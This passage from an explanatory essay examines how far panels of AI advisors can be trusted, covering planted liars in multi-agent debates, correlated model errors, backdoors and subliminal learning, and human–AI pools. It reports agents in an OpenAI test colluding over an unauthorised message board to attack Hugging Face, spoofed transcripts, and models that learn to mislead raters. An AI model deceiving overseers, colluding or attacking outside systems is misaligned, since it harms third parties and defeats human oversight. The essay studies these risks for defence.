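The panel experiments appear to contradict the theory more directly. In theory, seven participants who exchange unsigned messages can tolerate at most two liars. But in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that panels of seven AI agents, six of them malicious, reached the right final answer on seven to nine of ten school mathematics questions, depending on which agents were connected. The agents answered each question, read the answers of the agents they were connected to, and revised their own.

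The six "malicious" agents were copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo that were not trying to deceive anyone. The honest agent was GPT-4o mini, a stronger model. The published prompts for the mathematics questions call for a helpful assistant who solves the problem step by step, and none of them includes an instruction to lie. If the six had deliberately answered every question wrong, the panel's initial accuracy would have been at most one in seven, or 14%. It was 63% to 71%, so the six must have been right at least 57% to 67% of the time.

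An ordinary vote does well with members like these. If one agent is always right and the other six are each right 60% of the time, independently, at least four of the seven are right on 82% of questions. That is in the middle of the range that Zheng and colleagues report, so their result doesn't require any special resistance to attack. They also compared these panels with panels of "traditional" agents that repeat a fixed answer. The bad members of the traditional panels, unlike those above, were always wrong, and the panels failed when they had more than two or three of them.

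The same panels did much worse on questions that sound dangerous but may be harmless. Only 23% to 34% of the agents' initial responses were acceptable, and the share of questions with an acceptable final response ranged from 10% to 90% across networks.

In a second experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the six weaker agents were wrong on every question, but the panel's answer was still always right. A small classifier used each model's internal activations to estimate how likely that model's answer was to be right. The panel then chose the answer with the highest average estimate instead of counting votes, so six wrong agents had no advantage over one right one.

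The classifier gives the decision-maker a way to check answers. The researchers trained it on questions with known answers, and in separate tests it was right 84% to 95% of the time. The decision-maker therefore had a trusted sample to learn from, so the limits on counting votes don't apply. But the method needs access to every model's internals, and an attacker who runs its own agent could send false activations. The panel's perfect score also comes from only ten questions of each kind, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly.

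### One liar who claims to be certain

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a version for models whose activations nobody can read. Each agent states how confident it is, and the others adopt the answers of more confident agents. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, attacked this version by planting one agent that gave wrong answers and claimed to be 100% confident.

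Their main panels had four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and this one liar. They count the weak agents as Byzantine too, because these often pass on wrong answers even though they follow the rules. On 100 competition mathematics problems, the strong agents were right about 80% of the time before talking to the others, but only 41% to 50% of the time afterwards. One corrupt member out of seven is well inside the one-third bound, but the bound doesn't protect a panel if the procedure lets a liar set the weight of its own answer.

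In the alternative that Lee and colleagues propose, each agent ignores what the others claim about themselves.

1. It answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It reads the other agents' answers and scores them itself.
3. It discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the rest. The panel repeats steps 2 to 4 six times.

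With this method, the strong agents ended at 77% to 80% accuracy, and a majority vote of the final answers was right on 79% or 80% of problems. In a smaller test on 30 problems, replacing the weak agents with more liars, up to three in total, didn't consistently lower the panel's accuracy.

The contrast is clearest in a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more recent model, with four honest copies and three other agents acting as adversaries. The honest agents initially answered every problem from a hard mathematics competition correctly. Their accuracy then fell to 10% under the stated-confidence method, but only to 93% under the new one.

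A plain vote on the agents' first answers would have done better than either. It would have been right every time, because the four honest agents were always right and outnumbered the three adversaries. Discussion could only lower accuracy, and it took 91 model calls instead of seven. The method mostly protects good agents from bad ones without making the good ones more accurate. In the test with 100 problems, the panel was no more accurate than one strong agent working alone. With small open models the gain was modest, as the strong agents began at 68% and the panel ended at 72% to 74%.

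### Agreeing on a number that nobody can check

Berdoz and colleagues found mostly stalls in a number game that had no right answer, where the agents could settle on any number that an honest agent had started with. Of 600 runs without a saboteur, 41.6% ended in valid agreement, and larger groups did worse. Merely telling the better model that saboteurs might be present lowered its success rate from 75% to 59%.

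The classical theorems don't explain these stalls. Every agent, including the saboteurs, had to send the same message to everyone, so the saboteurs couldn't divide the group by telling agents different things. Because all the agents saw the same list of numbers, a short program could have avoided stalling by adopting the middle number from the first round. The theorems guarantee agreement among participants who follow a suitable procedure, but these agents had to improvise one.

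The stopping rule also made stalls more likely. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop. With eight honest agents and four saboteurs, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop unless a saboteur also did.

However, no procedure could have guaranteed a valid number. If nine agents start with different numbers and one is a saboteur, nothing distinguishes the saboteur's number from the others. The one-third bound applies to a weaker requirement, that honest participants who all start with the same value must end with it.

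A single deceptive member can also spoil a panel's work on questions that do have right answers. According to Berdoz and colleagues, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic found in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) that one deceptive agent was enough to cancel the gain from using a "mixture of agents". In this design, models read one another's drafts and combine them into a better answer. No threshold theorem covers it, because nothing limits how much one draft can influence the model that reads it.

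### An honest majority that still lost

The experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* comes closest to meeting the conditions of a theorem. Eight honest AI evaluators scored ten answers to one question, and the researchers added corrupt evaluators who gave full marks to a planted bad answer and zero to the rest. The panel combined the scores with a geometric median and chose a right answer with up to six corrupt evaluators, but chose the bad answer with seven.

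The panel therefore failed with eight of its 15 evaluators honest, because bias changed the winner before the number of dishonest evaluators reached the breakdown point. Disagreement among the honest evaluators makes such bias worse. Their scores for the best answer ranged from 66 to 100, and one wrong answer got a combined score of 83, close to the winner's 88. The planted answer was also easy to spot, since the researchers had inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. A more plausible one would probably have won with fewer than seven accomplices. This was a single question, so it illustrates the bias but doesn't measure how often it changes the winner.

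### Why the panels disagree

The table compares the results with the limits that apply to each design.

| Experiment | Planted members | Result | Limit that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, discussion | 6 of 7, weaker but not lying | Right on 7 to 9 of 10 mathematics questions | None on corruption, since all seven tried to be right |
| Zheng and colleagues, reading activations | 6 of 7, always wrong | Right on all 10 | None on votes, since a classifier checks the answers |
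| Lee and colleagues, stated confidence | 1 to 3 of 7 | Right on 0% to 60% of problems | No guarantee, since liars set their own weight |
| Lee and colleagues, agents score each other | 1 to 3 of 7 | Right on 55% to 93% | One half, since the researchers count the final answers |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 1 to 4, added to 8 honest agents | Mostly stalls | Not one third, since all agents see the same messages and the goal is stricter |
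| *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* | Up to 7, added to 8 honest evaluators | Right with 6, wrong with 7 | One half, with growing bias below it |

Weak attackers explain the most striking claim, since six agents who are usually right do not amount to an attack. They also explain why the filter that Anand and Pappas tested held up when more than a third of the agents were dishonest. When an attacker targeted a method's weak point, as the falsely confident agent did, one dishonest agent in seven was enough to defeat the method.

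Easy questions matter because the honest agents start with the right answers. A panel can also tolerate a liar on harder questions if its honest agents can still answer them. On another hard mathematics competition, AIME 2025, the strong agents in the study by Lee and colleagues initially answered 74% to 78% of problems correctly. Despite the liar, the panel's final vote was right on 77% to 83% of problems, but it was right on none under the stated-confidence method.

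That difference is also the best evidence that agents benefit from checking answers for themselves. Both methods were tested with the same kinds of agents, the same liar and the same questions. But they differ in more than who assigns the scores. One also discards answers and revises repeatedly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

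So AI panels can reach the right answer with more bad members than vote counting would allow, but only when the honest members, or a classifier, can recognise it. The classical limits have the same exception for checkable advice. The experiments show no such advantage when agents have nothing to check, as in the number game.

### Liars who only follow instructions

All the planted liars had simple instructions. The dishonest debaters argued for the wrong answer whenever they had to, and the adversaries in the panels gave wrong answers throughout. None of them behaved well for a long time and then lied on the question that mattered, which is what a patient attacker should do according to the theory of online learning.

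The AI debaters had also been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse liars. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. A model that had learned to deceive for its own ends might find tactics that a model prompted to deceive never tries. Questions about a short story also give such a model little chance to use an obfuscated argument, because a well-chosen quotation can often answer them.

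Most of the models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also far behind current systems. Newer systems could be better at lying, exposing lies or judging, so the old accuracy figures may not apply to them. The test with GPT-5.6 Sol used a recent model only for the honest side, while the adversaries repeated wrong answers taken from a weaker model.

These three debate studies also didn't use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters through reinforcement learning, which the original proposal calls for. Michael and colleagues admit that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy, in which case the judges' accuracy was partly due to the liars' mistakes. Testing this would require pushing dishonest debaters much harder to win, which Michael and colleagues thought might become practical only once AI systems could debate well.

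## Measurements of how often AI models fail together

In those experiments, the researchers knew how many advisors were corrupt because they had planted the corrupt ones. But when a company asks nine AI models from nine developers for advice, all of them may be honest, yet if they share a misconception, their votes are worth little more than one. The company therefore needs to know how many independent advisors its pool contains.

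### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this question decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and follows the majority. The method assumes that programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this assumption on 27 versions that programmers wrote from one specification. According to Ganssle, who edits *The Embedded Muse*, each version went through a million tests, and the results rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

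Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describe the versions as individually extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 100 million. If a tenth of each program's failures instead come from the same misleading sentence in the specification, both fail on about one input in 100,000, or 1,000 times as often.

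Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton showing that using several versions can still improve reliability even if their failures are related.

AI models now write the versions much more cheaply, with a similar result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Groups of three versions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five 44%. The share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the versions.

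### Counting independent advisors

One way to measure shared failure is to take the questions that two models both get wrong and count how often they give the same wrong answer. This works only if the questions have more than one possible wrong answer, because two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always agree.

Error correlation measures whether models fail on the same questions. It is 1 if two models always fail together, and 0 if one model's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails.

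The correlation can be converted into an effective number of advisors. Suppose N estimates each have variance σ², and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

An average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. The two are equal if

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For nine advisors, a correlation of 0.2 gives an effective number of about 3.5, and 0.77 gives about 1.3. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.77 it stays at about 1.3 even with a million advisors.

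The formula applies to averages of estimates that are equally noisy and equally correlated. It doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. For example, suppose two pools each have nine advisors who are right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.38 and an effective number of 2.2. In the first pool, all nine give the same member's answer on 38% of questions and answer independently on the rest, and the majority is right 82% of the time. In the second, they always answer independently, but each is right 90% of the time on the easy two thirds of questions and 30% of the time on the hard third. The majority is then right only 70% of the time, because on the hard questions it is wrong even more often than a single advisor.

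### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on the other, the figures were 60% and 33%.

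Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even if they had different origins. This may be because accurate models mostly fail when a wrong answer is especially tempting or the answer key is wrong. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

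Shared errors are a problem when one model grades another, because a judge with the same misconception will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

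The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a forecasting study in which Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from how Spiro measures errors, as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If one forecaster always answers 30% and another always 60%, their errors are perfectly correlated, because both depend on the same outcome. Some of the correlation therefore reflects events that were hard for anyone to foresee. The comparison with people is fair only if the earlier studies used a similar measure.

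Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, the website the questions came from. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, people's forecasts tended to move toward the models' forecasts, but also toward the truth. After accounting for the movement toward the truth, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so this result is weak evidence that the models had no influence.

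Before ChatGPT, people already tended to err in the same direction as the models on the same topics. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training data, so influence may have run from people to models. This comparison covers only five topics.

### What a panel of AI models is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 questions, their error correlation averaged 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel matched the majority of 100 human labels on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

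All nine models gave the same answer on 319 questions, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9%). Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46. Giving more accurate models more weight hardly helped.

Voting sometimes outperforms the best individual member. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 judge configurations, some of which used the same model with a different prompt. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but their combined vote outperformed every individual judge. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family contributed more than adding a new prompt.

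Newer and more accurate models do not seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models.

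Errors by leading models correlated weakly with errors by small open models, at 0.07 on average, so adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a harder set of comparisons about safety, those three were right 71% of the time individually but 68% by majority vote, while the mixed pool reached 71%.

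Models may appear similar partly because some questions are hard for all of them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), estimates of excess correlation shrank or reversed once the statistical model allowed some questions to be harder than others. However, the paper estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so it could not separate hard questions from shared misconceptions. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the accuracy that panels lost on any of three data sets. The cause matters to a developer who wants to build more varied models, but a company that only counts the models' votes loses accuracy in either case.

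In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. On any one question, repeated answers from the same model varied independently around that model's average answer. But the average was usually wrong, and averaging more answers could not remove that error. Across all the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent advisors. Debate among copies reduced their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

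The table compares the pools. The correlations come from different tasks and measures, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Pool | Error correlation | Effective number | Result of combining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | About equal to the best judge |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 | Better than every judge |
| Five small models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | Right on 60% of a subset, below the average judge's 63% |
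| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | Right on 93.3% |
| Six leading and five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 | Right on 91.5% |
| Three forecasting models (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 | Not measured |
| Thirty copies of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 | Error 1.7% lower than for one copy |

Choosing models that write differently seems to reduce shared failure without eliminating it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similarly 38 models write by testing how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their texts together rather than separately. They also compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote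 most similarly and 0.086 for those that wrote most differently.

### When some model is always right

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The vote did better than the average model, which scored about 75%, but worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

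The 98.4% figure is no higher than chance. Each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

The halving algorithm requires one advisor that is never wrong. The models didn't come close to meeting that requirement, even though at least one of them was right on 98.4% of the 305 questions, because different models were right on different questions. The best model was wrong on 29 questions, and all 15 models were wrong on five, so the algorithm would eventually have eliminated every model.

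The weighted majority algorithm's guarantee still holds when the best of 15 advisors makes 29 mistakes, but it is weak. It allows up to 79 mistakes, while the plain vote made 48. The randomised version limits the expected number to about 44. Both versions also need feedback on whether the advice was right, and a client who follows bad legal advice may not find out for years.

### Copies and shared corruption

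Error correlations describe honest mistakes, so they don't show how likely models are to be corrupt together. Two models might make quite different honest mistakes and still contain the same back door if both developers bought data from one poisoned source.

Copies of the same model are the clearest case of advisors failing together. Suppose, as in the earlier example of nine copies, that each separate model has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and that if a model is corrupt, all its copies are too. The table shows how often each honesty assumption fails for nine advisors.

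| Make-up of the pool | 1-of-9 fails | 5-of-9 fails | 7-of-9 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate models | One in a billion | 0.09% | 5.3% |
| Three models, three copies of each | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| Nine copies of one model | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the advisors are three copies each of three models, one corrupt model is enough to break the one-third bound. Using three models is therefore worse than using one by this standard, but much better if the procedure needs only one honest advisor.

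Separate models may also pick up traits from one another. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests it further. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes begins to name cats as its favourite animal, although its training data contains no mention of them.

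Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions given to the student. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training. Without instructions, this fell to 13%, close to the 9% measured before training.

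The evidence on transfer between different models is mixed. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required teacher and student to share a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named cats in a few percent of answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer to model-specific features of the signal. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models of different sizes and starting weights, and in one type of training, using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage.

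These experiments mostly involve harmless preferences, such as favourite animals, and a disposition to sabotage may not spread in the same way. Still, they show that filtering training data for visible signs of a trait may not be enough to keep a model from acquiring it. A company that wants independent advisors should therefore also check whether one model wrote training data for another.

### Seven hundred of 1,200 agents

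In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test carried out an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

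About 58% of these agents joined the attack, so an honest-majority assumption would have failed even if the other 500 had all been honest. Participants in the attack would have held a majority on about 70% of nine-agent panels drawn at random from the 1,200. The 58% covers only the OpenAI agents that used the board. It also doesn't measure how many agents would give a decision-maker false advice, which is different from joining an attack.

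A passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one agent that refused to take part and called the activity malicious. Such an agent protects the decision-maker only if it reports what it has seen to somebody who can act. Checking the records afterwards is not a full substitute, because according to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

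The agents ran in separate sandboxes, restricted environments meant to isolate them, but the message board connected them. As with the bridges whose keys one intruder could reach, the protection was weaker than the number of nominally separate parties implied.

A low average rate can hide this danger, as with clusters of faulty raters. If one group of agents in 100 behaved like this one and the other 99 never misbehaved, the average rate would be 0.58%. A panel of nine would have a corrupt majority about once in a billion panels if that rate were spread evenly across all agents, but about once in 140 if each panel came from a single group.

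## Pools that mix human and AI advisors

A decision-maker who worries that AI models will fail together can add people to the pool. An attacker who plants a back door in a model by poisoning its training data would still need another method, such as a bribe, to corrupt a doctor. People and models may also make different honest mistakes, so each can correct the other. Both advantages depend on the people not taking their answers from the models.

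### Pooling answers given separately

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. It used 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis, and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered there. Five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most probable diagnoses for the same cases. The physicians and models answered separately, and a computer combined their lists. It gave one point to the first diagnosis on a list, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. It then multiplied the points by a weight that reflected how accurate the source had been on other cases.

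Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five models combined beat 85% of physicians. Even so, adding one physician to any single model improved its results. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The table shows how often one advisor listed the right diagnosis when another had missed it.

| Who missed the right diagnosis | Who might supply it | How often they did | How often they list it over all cases |
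|---|---|---|---|
| A model | One physician | 30–38% | 51% |
| A model | Five physicians combined | 55–65% | 78% |
| One physician | A model | 31–51% | 46–66% |
| Five physicians combined | A model | 17–32% | 46–66% |

The third column is lower than the fourth in every row, so cases that are hard for physicians also tend to be hard for models. The percentages imply an error correlation of about 0.3 between one physician and one model. Their errors are far from independent, but less correlated than those of leading models on a different task, where Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56.

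When a physician and a model both gave a wrong diagnosis, they were less likely to give the same one than two models were. This helps a great deal in medicine because there are so many possible diagnoses. The terminology that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so advisors who are wrong tend to name different disorders and the correct diagnosis gets more votes than any one of them. The advantage disappears on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a program is safe, because every advisor who is wrong gives the same answer.

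Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit on what to expect in a clinic, because editors had chosen the cases partly for their teaching value. The models are also several generations old. The study covers only honest mistakes, since the researchers excluded users whom the platform had flagged for behavior such as typing random characters.

### People who see the AI's answer first

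Most offices and hospitals combine people and AI differently, by having the model give its answer and then a person decide. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used this arrangement. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content.

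In a later trial that fits this pattern, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although the model did well alone. Another trial of GPT-4, on decisions about patient care, found a modest improvement.

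The results of Zöller and colleagues don't contradict these, because the two arrangements fail in different ways. A person advised by a better model can go wrong by overruling its right answers or accepting its wrong ones. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), each physician who saw AI advice corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses. They also gave up some right ones, but every physician's accuracy rose overall.

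Advice from a model can make each person in a group more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. Suppose nine people are each right 75% of the time, independently, so that their majority is right 95% of the time. They then see the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time, and anyone who disagrees with it switches with probability one half. Each person is now right 77.5% of the time, but the majority is right only 84% of the time. When the model is wrong, everyone who was right may switch to its answer, and a few switches can be enough to make the majority wrong.

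Real people share errors even without AI, so the damage may be smaller than this. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) studied people learning to diagnose cancer and combined their answers into committees. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and majority votes 70.5%. Majority votes would have been right 75.6% of the time if people's errors had been independent. Using AI during the task roughly halved the study's measure of shared errors, from 47.1 to 25.7, so good advice can evidently correct mistakes that many people share.

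### Counting sets of advisors that could fall together

The k-of-N thresholds treat all advisors alike, so they poorly describe a pool in which three models come from one company. In 1997, Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer generalised the thresholds by replacing the number with an adversary structure, a list of every set of advisors that could be corrupt at the same time. If at most four of nine advisors can be corrupt, the list contains all 126 sets of four and every smaller set.

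An honest majority then becomes the condition that no two sets on the list together cover the whole pool, and the one-third bound becomes the condition that no three sets do. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* calls these conditions Q² and Q³. Fitzi and Hirt explain that Q² and Q³ replace the limits of one half and one third in secure computation without cryptography.

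The first condition rules out the problem of the two equal camps. If the advisors report to one trusted collector and honest advisors are always right, the camp that gives the wrong answer must be on the list. The two camps together make up the whole pool, and under the first condition no two sets on the list can cover the whole pool, so the other camp can't be on the list. The collector therefore follows the camp that is not on the list.

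This rule can beat a simple majority vote. Suppose a pool has five models from developer A, two from developer B and two people, and only one of these three groups can be corrupt. If A's five models say "safe" and the other four advisors say "unsafe", the majority says "safe". But A's models could all be corrupt, while the other four come from two groups and so could not all be corrupt at once. The program is therefore unsafe.

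A pool might instead have three models from A, three from B and three people. If one cause could corrupt all of A's models, another all of B's, and a third all the people, the list has three sets of three. Any two sets cover only six of the nine advisors, so the first condition holds, but all three cover the whole pool, so the second fails. The advisors can safely report to a trusted collector, but they can't be sure of reaching agreement among themselves by unsigned messages.

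The answer changes with the people's circumstances.

| The three people | Largest sets that could be corrupt at once | No two cover the pool | No three cover the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause could corrupt all three | A's models; B's models; the people | Holds | Fails |
| At most two could be corrupt together | A's models; B's models; any two people | Holds | Holds |
| All three consult A's models | A's models and the people; B's models | Fails | Fails |
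| Two consult A's models, the third consults nobody | A's models and two people; B's models; the third person | Holds | Fails |

In the third row, whoever corrupts A's models gains six of the nine votes. If B's three models disagree with the other six advisors, the collector can't tell which group is corrupt. In the fourth row, one person who consults nobody is enough to restore the first condition. But whenever the two developers' models disagree, the result depends on that person being honest and right.

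Hirt and Tschudi argue in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation* that such lists describe small pools more realistically than thresholds do. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the pool, but the harder problem is knowing which sets to list. Ronin's users would have listed its nine keys separately and then been falsely reassured by the mathematics.

### How far people follow a wrong model

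Treating A's models and the people who consult them as one set assumes that those people always follow A. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, measure how close this assumption is to the truth.

In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, so if accuracy was unaffected on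 the three cases without errors, it fell by about 37 points on the other three.

Advisors that earn trust before they mislead can do more damage. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

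| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If nine very experienced radiologists read each image separately, a majority would be right on about 99% of images after a correct suggestion from the model and 39% after a wrong one. Treating the model and its readers as a single corrupt set is close to accurate for the least experienced radiologists. These figures don't predict error rates in practice, because the researchers simulated the system and no hospital would keep a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 images.

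Giving reasons for an AI's recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in actual clinics that found no sign of specialists copying a chatbot's reports. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling the notes of specialists who had received a report from the notes of those who had not. But nobody planted errors in the reports, so the trial doesn't show what those specialists would have done with a wrong one.

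### Models that learn what people approve of

People's judgments can depend on a model even when they don't intend to consult it. RLHF may reward wrong answers whose faults raters tend to miss, and people who later check the model's answers are likely to miss the same faults.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported direct evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge a model's answers before and after such training. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten to check a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points across three set-ups, while correctness hardly changed. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

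The result is weaker than it looked. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its average length. The model usually didn't have enough of the story to determine the right answer, and the reward model that scored it was given none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story to both, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose along with its reward. With the newer model, accuracy didn't fall during training even when they shortened the stories again. They fixed only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. Wen's team replied that such cuts are common in training, and that hurried raters don't read long documents either.

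*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that models made more unfounded positive claims after RLHF, and that the increase was largest when the model had no information about the truth. Approval training seems most likely to produce bluffing when neither the model nor the rater can check the answer, and a decision-maker most needs independent advisors on those questions. If developers A and B both train on the approval of similar raters, their models could learn to exploit the same blind spots. The whole pool, including the human advisors, might then fail together.

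### Advisors who talk to each other

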